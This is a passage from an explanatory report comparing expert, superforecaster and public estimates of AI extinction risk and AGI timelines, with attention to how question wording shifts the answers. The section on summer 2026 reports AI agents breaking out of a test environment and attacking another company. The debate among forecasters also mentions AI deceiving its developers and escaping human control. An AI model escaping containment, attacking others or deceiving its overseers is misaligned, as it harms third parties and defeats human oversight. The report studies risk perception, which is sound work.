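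The Delphi study also shows how easily a summary can omit this disagreement. Its introduction says that the XPT's forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. That was the AI specialists' median, and the introduction doesn't mention the superforecasters' 0.38%.

### Do the specialists simply know more?

Missing information looks like a minor cause of superforecasters' low estimates at most. After they had read and argued about AI for 80 hours, their median rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. By the end of the project, each side could also list the other's best arguments much as the other side would put them. Rosenberg and colleagues concede that a deeper understanding may take longer to reach.

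It is also unclear which kind of knowledge matters more. Machine learning specialists should be better at judging whether AI will learn to deceive its developers. Whether it could then defeat several armies and kill people on every continent depends on weapons, logistics and the behaviour of states, which few AI researchers study. Superforecasters may have the advantage there, because they earned their reputation largely on questions about politics and economics. On the XPT questions settled by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, so their records don't show which group's risk estimates are better.

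### Who gets counted as an expert?

How the specialists were selected probably explains more. According to the XPT's own report, 42% of its specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people join that movement because they worry about threats to humanity, and some of the specialists studied such threats for a living. LEAP's more mixed panel gave lower estimates. The panels differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that the XPT's expert group was partly made up of people who were already worried.

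The XPT's specialists also gave higher figures than its superforecasters for every other threat that could cause extinction, including nuclear war and disease. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the specialists gave 6% and the superforecasters 1%, according to 80,000 Hours. Knowledge of AI wouldn't explain why the two groups disagreed about disease. But the gap was much wider for AI than for the other threats, so a generally gloomier outlook can't be the whole explanation either.

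Superforecasters are also a selected group. They qualified by doing well on questions that typically closed within about a year, when the best guess is often that little will change. Expecting little change is useful for predicting elections, but it could make them worse at predicting the effects of a technology with no precedent. No one has yet tested superforecasters on anything like it.

### Two kinds of precedent

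The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as the arrival of humans was for large mammals on most continents. Both groups were using base rates, meaning the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. It is hard to decide which past cases are similar, and these two choices lead to very different forecasts even before anyone considers evidence about AI itself.

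The groups also disagreed about whether extinction or survival needs a special explanation. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while several concerned participants said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. If extinction requires five independent failures, each with a 50% chance, the risk is about 3%. If survival requires five independent safeguards to work, each with a 90% chance, the risk is about 41%. Neither set of assumptions is absurd, and someone who starts with one may never consider the other. The sceptics summarised the opposing case well, but they left out the argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

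A reader who commented on the institute's results argued that the concerned group has to rely on long chains of reasoning because it is predicting a break with the past, while the sceptics only have to point to the past. Another replied that needing such chains doesn't make them more reliable, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to convince proven forecasters is a bad sign. This reply gives the concerned group a good reason to be less confident, but a weaker reason to go as low as 0.12%, which requires near-certainty that the whole argument fails.

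### Will people step in?

Many of the sceptics expected society to notice the danger and respond. One thought that AI specialists underestimate how many safeguards there will be and how much even imperfect ones can help. Concerned participants replied that companies are already skipping precautions they could afford, and that competition will get worse as AI becomes more valuable.

This belief changed participants' estimates more visibly than anything else in the project. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the political response to AI in spring 2023 as a reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public attention had made a slowdown in research seem more likely. None of the 11 raised their estimate, although GPT-4 had just shown how quickly AI was improving.

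LEAP's experts had a similar argument three years later. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. We can probably test this part of the disagreement soonest, because LEAP's panellists think a smaller disaster is likely by 2050. Such a disaster would reassure the sceptics only if governments acted on the warning, which would have to come well before the larger catastrophe to help the rest of us.

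## What does the general public expect?

In polls with worded answer choices, many Americans, often a majority, say that AI is likely to destroy humanity or that there is a real risk it will. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for probabilities, they gave even a far smaller disaster a much lower probability than experts did. The public also seems to expect AI to improve only slightly over the next ten years.

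### Answers in words

From 23 to 27 October 2025, the polling company YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 US adults for Yahoo. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) reports that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity". The statement had no deadline, and respondents had to decide for themselves what "destroy humanity" meant.

A poll the following year got about half that figure. According to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% of registered voters said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Extinction is a narrower outcome than destruction, which could include the collapse of civilisation.

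The news outlet POLITICO asked Americans about the size of the risk in mid-September 2026, when warnings from Anthropic employees were in the headlines. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes POLITICO as writing that 63% of Americans say AI "could destroy humanity one day". That figure combines all three groups, the largest of which called the risk only moderate.

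Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", including 38% who were very concerned.

| Date | Sample | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
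| 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | They are concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The share of people who agree rises as the claim gets weaker. Almost anything powerful "could potentially" threaten human survival, so a person can agree with the last statement and still think the danger is remote. The result was similar when YouGov asked a comparably mild question in a December poll of 1,287 UK adults, 75% of whom were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity.

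Another problem with questions about concern is that respondents may be reporting how bad the outcome would be instead of how likely they think it is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be very concerned about it. Results also vary a good deal between pollsters. In late 2024, YouGov found that 36% of 1,110 US adults were concerned that AI would end the human race, according to MarketingProfs. A survey the same year by the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, found that more than 50% were concerned about AI's existential threats, according to NDTV.

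Some poll questions include a condition. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which also campaigns on AI risk, found that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". People who expect good safeguards can agree with that and still be fairly optimistic, and "significant harm" includes harms much less severe than extinction.

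It is therefore hard to say whether the public is more worried than AI researchers. In the 2024 ESPAI round, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. A researcher who gave exactly 10% might well choose "moderate risk" in POLITICO's poll, which would make the two groups look alike. The same researcher couldn't call the destruction of humanity "likely" in Yahoo's poll, and so would seem much calmer than the average American.

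### Answers with numbers and dates

In LEAP's ninth wave, members of the public also estimated the chance of a smaller AI disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that they gave it a 35% chance, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters.

Human extinction caused by AI would easily meet that threshold, so someone who gives the event a 35% chance can't consistently give more than 35% to AI wiping out humanity by 2050, and should presumably give much less.

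The gap may arise partly because the public and forecasters imagine different causes. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. People who know AI mainly through chatbots may not have thought of it causing a power grid to fail.

People asked for a percentage can still give a high one, as at the Harvard event on AI risk, where the average was 50.5%. That audience was self-selected, so LEAP's public panel is a much better guide to ordinary opinion, but the panel's 35% is for a far milder disaster. Asking for odds instead of percentages can also change such answers.

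The best evidence on how fast the public expects AI to improve is a YouGov (2026) poll that asked about a specific date but did not ask for probabilities. Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov asked 1,099 US adult citizens to compare AI with people who do various things professionally, both now and "a decade from now" (2036). Each respondent saw a random 15 of the 22 activities. The table gives the share who thought AI was, or would be, somewhat or much better than the professionals.

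| Activity | Better now | Better in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Performing surgery | 14% | 21% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |
| Judging court cases | 10% | 13% |

Across all 22 activities, the average share rises from 19% to 23%. Adding people who expect AI to be about equal to professionals by 2036 brings the share above half for only five activities: translation, software, weather forecasting, personalised recommendations and predicting the stock market. For court cases, the share is then 26%.

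These figures are shares of people, so they aren't directly comparable with ESPAI's 35–39% probability of HLMI by 2036. The small change between the two columns is more informative. Most of the public expects 2036 to look much like 2026, whereas the researchers ESPAI surveyed expect AI to be well short of HLMI in 2026 but to have a fair chance of reaching it by 2036.

### Why don't the answers fit together?

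Some of the conflict comes from different deadlines. Yahoo's statement had no deadline, while LEAP's question stops at 2050. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 51% of Americans thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to go extinct within the next thousand years, but only 18% thought so about the next ten. That question covered every cause, not only AI, but it shows that many people can consider extinction likely without expecting it soon.

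A deadline alone can't easily explain the difference, though. Suppose a woman thinks AI will probably destroy humanity one day, meaning she gives it more than a 50% chance, and gives a 35% chance to a major AI disaster by 2050. Even if she counts only extinction as a major disaster, at least 15 percentage points of her probability of extinction must fall after 2050. If extinction makes up only a tenth of that 35%, at least 46 points must. She might have good reasons to expect no major disaster before 2050 and extinction afterwards, but it seems unlikely that many poll respondents have worked out such a view.

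They may be using "likely" loosely. In the same Yahoo poll, 61% thought it likely that AI will keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it likely that AI will advance so far that people lose control of it. Those shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents called both futures likely. Both could happen, because people fail to control many things that are less intelligent than they are, but few people would expect both. Many respondents probably take "somewhat likely" to mean that something could well happen. If so, they could call several incompatible futures likely, and might describe even a 35% chance that way.

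The same answers could also come from a habit of agreeing with whatever a pollster proposes. Yahoo's poll had five such statements. The other two were that AI will be able to do "any intellectual task a human can" (64%) and that it will help solve problems such as cancer and climate change (60%). Between 53% and 64% of respondents found each of the five likely, although some were hopeful and others alarming. A pollster could measure the effect by showing a random half of the sample the opposite statement, that AI will never destroy humanity, and seeing how many people found that likely too.

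However, people's tendency to agree with survey statements can't be the main source of the fear. POLITICO's respondents chose from several levels of risk rather than agreeing with a single statement, and 37% still picked "significant" or "almost certain". Of Yahoo's five statements, the one about the destruction of humanity also got the least agreement, so respondents were paying some attention to the content.

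Many people have given the subject little thought. In the Yahoo poll, 42% had never used an AI chatbot. On average, about 20% of respondents in YouGov's April poll weren't sure how AI would compare with professionals in ten years. Elon University's *Poll* surveyed 1,005 US adults in July 2025. They were more likely than experts to answer "don't know" about AI's effects on human abilities, but also considerably more negative about how it will affect people's curiosity, creativity and decision-making.

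People seem both frightened of AI and unimpressed by it. This may be because someone who hasn't thought about ten years of technical progress answers every question from a general feeling that AI is unreliable and bad for society. They would then say both that AI threatens humanity and that it will never be much good at surgery. LEAP's members have to explain their forecasts, so their numbers probably reflect more thought than answers to an online poll.

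In the late 2024 poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending the human race, 13 points more than among adults in general. Respondents rated their own knowledge, so the figure may partly reflect confidence rather than expertise, but it still counts against the idea that fear of extinction would fade if people knew more.

Recent news can't explain the puzzle either, because the puzzle predates it. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Loose wording and missing deadlines seem to be the most important causes, but the polls don't show how much each contributes. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same people for an answer in words and a percentage, about the same event and deadline.

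### How much does it matter to voters?

Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI could cause extinction but left it out of their top two. They made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. This doesn't show that they "don't care", as the poll's headline says, because they could name only two issues, and someone who expects extinction in a hundred years may still vote on the price of food. Surveys have found a similar gap between the probabilities AI researchers give and what they name as their main concern.

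Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives, and that opinion could then change fast. He compares it to the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights. Polls showed the idea was unpopular, but didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened.

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) notes that AI wasn't among the 16 worries listed in a March 2026 Gallup survey, in which healthcare ranked first. Respondents couldn't choose a worry that wasn't listed, so AI's absence reflects what Gallup chose to ask about more than how worried the public is about AI.

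An open question is a fairer test of public concern because it doesn't suggest AI as an answer. One survey asked British adults to name, without prompting, the three things most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. About 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics. Yet 75% of Britons said they were concerned when YouGov suggested AI as a threat to humanity.

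YouGov (2023) has also asked Britons to pick up to three possible causes of human extinction from a list. In 2016, 5% chose robots or AI, and the share rose by 10 points in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Even then, 50% of Britons thought first of everyday matters such as jobs when AI came up, and 18% thought first of humanity's survival, according to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*.

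Americans also worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. In an earlier YouGov survey, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, compared with 41% about a technology ending the human race.

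### Did the summer of 2026 change people's minds?

Between July and September 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another AI company, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his warning about extinction, and the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Most of the September polls came after these events, but few repeated a question from earlier in the year.

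In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed since March. The question wasn't about extinction, so fear of extinction could have risen without changing the answers. But the result does suggest that people's overall view of AI didn't change much over the summer.

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, the same share as in 2023 but up from 37% in 2021. Between 2023 and 2026, that share rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans.

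YouGov has the longest series of American polls on human extinction from AI. Concern fell from 46% in April 2023 to 43% that November (YouGov, 2023) and 36% in late 2024, then rose during 2025 (YouGov, 2025). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Unless moderates have become much less worried, more Americans now fear extinction from AI than in 2023.

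The summer's events probably do not explain all of that rise. In Pew's June survey, taken before the attack and the resignation, concern about AI in daily life among liberal Democrats had risen from 45% in 2023 to 63%. Pew asked a different question, but the increase was almost as large as the one YouGov found among liberals.

Some of the change may still be recent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed the same week's warnings. POLITICO's 63% is higher than Yahoo's 53% from the year before, but the pollsters and questions were different, so the two results can't be treated as a trend. Our World in Data warns that comparable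 long-run data on attitudes to AI is rare.

The party divide also depends on the question. In POLITICO's poll, 17% of people who voted Democratic in 2024 thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the same share as among people who voted Republican. Democratic voters were more likely to see a significant risk, by 26% to 17%.

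## How much do the numbers depend on how the question is put?

Some wording changes in these surveys make almost no difference, but one lowered the answers by a factor of nearly a million. When random groups from the same population answer different versions of a question, a large gap between their answers must come from the difference between the versions.

### Every task or every job

In every round, ESPAI's respondents have put FAOL (every job) decades later than HLMI (every task), even though machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The table shows when the average forecast reaches 50%. The figures for the first two rounds come from Grace and colleagues, and those for the third come from Portfolio.

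| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years | FAOL wait divided by HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The gap between the FAOL and HLMI dates has nearly halved since 2022, but only because both have moved closer to the present. FAOL is still about four times as far away as HLMI. The gap is much smaller at low probabilities. In the 2023 forecasts, HLMI reached a 10% chance in 2027 and FAOL in 2037.

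The gap between HLMI and FAOL also appears in the raw 2023 answers, so AI Impacts' averaging doesn't create it. In Adamczewski's tables of those answers, the median respondent who had to name a number of years gave 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI and 70 years for the same chance of FAOL.

Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations, which are hard to separate because the two sets of questions differ in more than one way.

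Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Those answering about FAOL may therefore have allowed for a war or a collapse, but this can't be the main reason their estimates were lower. In 2023 the mean chance within ten years was 18.3% for HLMI and 6.0% for FAOL. Even if a disruption would always prevent automation, respondents would have to put the chance of one within ten years at about two-thirds (1 − 6.0/18.3) to produce that difference, and few AI researchers can think it that likely.

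Another possibility is that respondents imagine physical work when they think about jobs but not when they think about tasks. The survey offers some evidence against this. Before estimating FAOL, respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The most common answers were computer and mathematical jobs (91), followed by jobs in the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts and media (39). Many respondents seem to have named jobs similar to their own. Healthcare involves a lot of physical work, but the jobs in the two largest groups mostly don't.

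Naming that occupation may have made people more cautious. They had also just estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Someone who has thought about what a surgeon does all day may give a later date than someone who has only read the phrase "every task". AI Impacts could test this by asking a random group the FAOL question without the preceding questions.

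Some respondents may also have estimated when machines will replace workers, although both definitions cover only feasibility. AI Impacts tests its questions by asking people to think aloud as they answer, and Grace and colleagues say this experience makes such a misreading seem possible. Sarma and colleagues misread FAOL this way while reviewing AGI forecasts, so a respondent who spends only a few minutes on the question could too. This explanation has more support than the others, but nobody knows how many of the 56 years it accounts for.

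Respondents may also think a job is more than a collection of tasks. A person might believe that machines will soon do each thing a head teacher does, yet doubt that a machine could run a school. If so, the two dates differ partly because the questions mean different things, and the later date is closer to what most readers would understand by machines replacing human workers.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

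Grace and colleagues found that in 2023, the forecast reached a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) after 34 years among respondents asked for probabilities, and after 17 among those asked for years. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023, and larger than the 11-year difference between respondents who were undergraduates in Asia and those from other regions.

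Adamczewski's tables of the median answers show how this effect combines with the choice of milestone:

| Question (2023) | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |

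Respondents asked for the probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by given years put both the 10% point and the 50% point twice as far in the future as those asked for the years in which it would reach given probabilities. Depending on how the question was put, the same survey gives the median researcher's estimate of the chance that machines will be able to do all human work by 2043 as 50%, 30% or 2%.

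The effect also appears with nearer, more concrete milestones. When AI Impacts asked how likely it was that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When it asked other respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

The formats may give different results partly because asking when the chance will reach 90% suggests that it eventually will. A doubter can answer "never", but entering 0% for a particular year is a less dramatic way to express the same doubt.

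Comparisons between rounds are more reliable than the dates themselves, because every round combines the two question formats in the same way. Both formats gave shorter forecasts in 2023 than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, and the longer of the two was 34 years.

### Percentages or odds

An experiment that Ezra Karger and colleagues reported with the XPT produced a far larger effect. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, the experimenters gave people examples of unlikely events unrelated to AI, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those given without this prompting. A drop of that size would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 15 million. By comparison, the XPT's AI specialists and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight.

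AI Impacts describes the sample only as "a group of respondents". They were not the researchers who take ESPAI, and Katja Grace, who wrote the FAQ, leaves open whether people with a strong quantitative education would react the same way.

The experiment also changed the answer format and gave examples at the same time, so separate groups would be needed to tell how much each change contributed. The "1 in X" format makes a tiny probability as easy to enter as a large one, whereas asking for a percentage may prompt people to think of whole numbers from 0 to 100. The examples could also have affected answers, since they let anyone who thinks extinction is less likely than death by lightning know that X must be above 300,000. Including Russian roulette, at 1 in 6, might have raised estimates instead.

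Grace doubts that the result undermines ESPAI. She argues that someone who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and if 5% means less than 1%, it isn't clear what those answers mean. As far as she knows, the effect has appeared only once, and she notes that the lower answers wouldn't necessarily be more reliable. If people did stand by the lower numbers, she would expect those who think a lot about AI risk to revise their estimates sharply downwards, but in ESPAI their estimates are no lower than other respondents'.

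This is a good argument against the idea that respondents round a tiny number up to 5%. It is a weaker argument against the possibility that they have no particular number in mind and use 5% to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about". In that case, 10% and 50% would express more worry, and the spread of answers would be the same. The respondents who had thought a lot about AI also answered in percentages, so their figures don't show what odds they would have given. AI Impacts could find out by asking a random part of its next sample for odds, without giving examples.

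### Versions that make little difference

Changing the extinction question has had little effect on the median answer. In 2023, every version had a median of 5% except the one about losing control of AI.

The 2024 means were even closer, at 18.3% for the general version and 18.2% for all three extinction-or-disempowerment versions together. If about half of the respondents saw the general version, as in 2023, the other two versions must have averaged about 18.1%. One of these is limited to loss of control and the other to the next 100 years, so answers to both should be lower than answers to the general version, or at most equal.

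A researcher could reasonably give the same answer with and without the 100-year limit. Suppose they put the total risk at 5% and think nine tenths of it falls within 100 years. Their consistent answer for that period is 4.5%, which most people would enter as 5%. Many researchers expect HLMI this century, and they may think that humanity will either lose control soon afterwards or learn to keep it, which would put most of the risk within 100 years.

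Respondents may also have paid little attention to the deadline. Each saw only one version of the question, so nothing prompted them to consider how much risk the deadline excluded. Participants in the XPT, who gave forecasts for several dates, gave much lower figures for the earlier ones. If AI Impacts gave another random group a deadline of 20 years and the median stayed at 5%, that would be strong evidence that respondents mostly ignore the deadline.

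The higher median for losing control is harder to justify. Naming a cause may have raised estimates by making the disaster easier to imagine, or a small change in the answers may have moved the median from one round number to the next.

AI Impacts takes the similar medians as a sign that its finding is robust. They do show that the 5% figure doesn't depend on one particular wording. But the versions differ in meaning, which makes the similarity less reassuring, since people who give the same answer to different questions may not be thinking hard about either. All the versions also ask for percentages, so comparing them doesn't test the effect of asking for odds instead, as the odds experiment did.

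### What LEAP's 23% measures

In its first report, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but that figure was the share of the panel that experts expected to choose it in 2030. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the project, also gave 28% for the slow scenario, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

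The fullest criticism comes from titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A prediction about how a panel will vote depends on what happens and on how the panel will judge it. For the rapid scenario, the expected share of votes is:

P(rapid) × share if rapid + P(not rapid) × share if not rapid

One expert might give rapid progress a 10% chance, and expect 95% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. Their expected share of the panel choosing rapid progress is 9.5 + 13.5, or 23%. Another might give rapid progress a 30% chance, and expect 70% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 3% if it doesn't. Their expected share is also about 23%. The expected share equals the probability of the scenario if the expert thinks the panel will be unanimous and correct.

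The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. titotal reports that the institute uses squared error, under which an expert scores best by giving the expected share. Under absolute error, the first expert should instead answer 15%, the share in the more likely case. Few people would work this out during a long survey.

titotal suspects that many panellists answered a simpler question. The text ran to three and a half pages, most of it describing the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what the panel had to predict. One superforecaster, David Mathers, later admitted that he had misread it. Oddly, this could make the original headline more accurate, because panellists who misread the question may have entered their own probability of rapid progress. Nobody knows how many did so, which makes the 23% hard to interpret in either sense.

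Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also points out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) that respondents had only three scenarios to choose from. Even the slow one was ambitious, with AI doing fairly standard tasks in homes and factories, and household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some modern homes. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard put the chance of such capabilities by the end of 2030 well below 0.1%. A panellist who agreed would still have to choose "slow" as the closest match, so the 28% includes expectations of much less progress than that scenario describes.

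Reading descriptions of three ambitious futures might also have raised people's expectations. The experts predicted that only 28% of the panel would choose "slow", which suggests that most of them didn't find that scenario wildly optimistic. But they gave that answer after reading the descriptions, so it can't show what they would have said without them.

The institute corrected its wording but defended the question. It can't score a direct forecast of rapid progress, because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but it can count votes. Ezra Karger, who helped to answer the criticism, also argued that the panel's collective judgment is more trustworthy than any one member's. Even if a panellist will call progress rapid whatever happens, it is useful to know what he expects his colleagues to say. Karger added that the report had five main findings, each with several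 pieces of evidence, and that this question had little effect on them.

titotal agreed that the rest of the report stood, but thought that this was one of only a handful of its 18 questions about AI progress in general, and the one that readers were most likely to quote. The suggested remedy is to ask for the probability of each scenario directly, and then ask how the panel will vote. This would keep a question that the institute can score without making readers guess at the experts' own views.

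### Before comparing two figures

Between the 2022 and 2024 dates, researchers' forecasts moved 18 years earlier for HLMI and 66 years earlier for FAOL. Comparing the 2022 date for FAOL, 2164, with the 2024 date for HLMI, 2042, would wrongly suggest a shift of 122 years. A change between two dates is worth taking seriously if both refer to the same milestone and both sets of respondents were asked for the same thing, either years or probabilities. ESPAI rounds meet both conditions, though neither date may be accurate.

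In comparing two extinction figures, it matters most whether people answered in percentages or odds and what examples they saw first. The deadline matters too, but the difference between two surveys may be larger if one of them had people consider several dates together. For any forecast, it also matters whether people predicted the event itself or somebody's later verdict on it. In the XPT's and LEAP's questions about AGI, they predicted the verdict.

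Small differences between differently worded surveys usually don't need an explanation. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on these questions "undefined or unstable", because it changes so much with the form of the question. Asking for a year instead of a probability can shift the HLMI estimate by 17 years, so a five-year gap between two surveys may not reflect a difference in what their respondents believe.

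## Have such forecasts been accurate, and can an extinction probability be trusted?

People who forecast AI progress in 2022 mostly expected it to be slower than it has been. Their estimates of extinction risk are much harder to check, and some critics think governments should ignore such estimates.

### Forecasts that have come due

Researchers often grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, while a forecast of 2% scores 0.96 if the event happens. To do well over many questions, forecasters have to be well calibrated, so that about one in ten of the events they rate at 10% happen.

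By September 2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities participants assigned in 2022 to results that AI later achieved. The table's first three rows are benchmarks of competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and questions about long texts.

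| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the olympiad, the superforecasters' 2.3% gives a Brier score of 0.95 and the specialists' 8.6% gives 0.84, so both groups would have done far better by answering 50%. If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the specialists'. But all four depended on language models getting better at reasoning, so a single wrong belief in 2022 could have caused all four errors, which makes the record closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

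By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the corresponding forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million. The specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better record on AI may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about the technology they work on.

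Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. The no-change rule is no use for estimating the risk of extinction, because it would give a probability of zero every year and be right until extinction happened.

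Shorter-range forecasts have been more accurate. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in a survey about AI progress in 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI. Predicting one year ahead is easier than predicting three, and people who volunteer for such a survey probably follow AI closely.

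LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2026 aren't due yet, but one is already too low. The median member of its public panel expected METR's record for software tasks at 80% reliability to reach 3 hours by the end of the year, while the superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had already passed 3 hours in May.

ESPAI's milestones are harder to score because no one officially judges whether AI has reached them. In the 2016 round, the forecast gave AI a 50% chance of writing good high-school essays by 2026, and chatbots were doing so by 2023. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues reported at least a 50% chance by 2028 for each of several harder tasks, including building a payment-processing website from scratch, writing a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's new one, and downloading and fine-tuning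 a language model without help. If AI does all of these in 2026 or 2027, that won't prove the researchers wrong, since a 50% date should turn out to be too late about half the time. It would be evidence of bias only if far more than half of a long list of tasks were achieved early.

We can partly check a group's calibration before the outcome is known by looking at how its forecasts change. Forecasters who already expect to move their date earlier next year should move it now, so a well-calibrated group's revisions shouldn't be predictably earlier or later. If anything, the date should move slightly later with each year that passes without HLMI. ESPAI's date has instead moved earlier in all three rounds since 2016. Three moves are too few to prove much, especially as different people answered each time, but they fit the XPT's results.

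### Why the errors matter more for AGI dates

These errors suggest that many forecast dates for AGI may be too late, particularly those from people who were surprised by the benchmark results. It is unclear by how much, because AI can do better than forecast on exam questions and still be unable to do most jobs.

Individual abilities may also be less predictable than average performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, which models abruptly got better at when prompted to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. A forecaster could therefore get the general trend right and still fail to predict when AI will gain the last ability needed for AGI.

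An estimate of extinction depends not only on when AGI arrives but also on beliefs about whether advanced AI would threaten people, whether it could kill all of them and whether anyone would stop it. None of the AI results in the table tests those beliefs. Correcting the arrival date also has a limited effect. When asked to assume AGI by 2070, the XPT's superforecasters still gave an estimate well below the specialists'.

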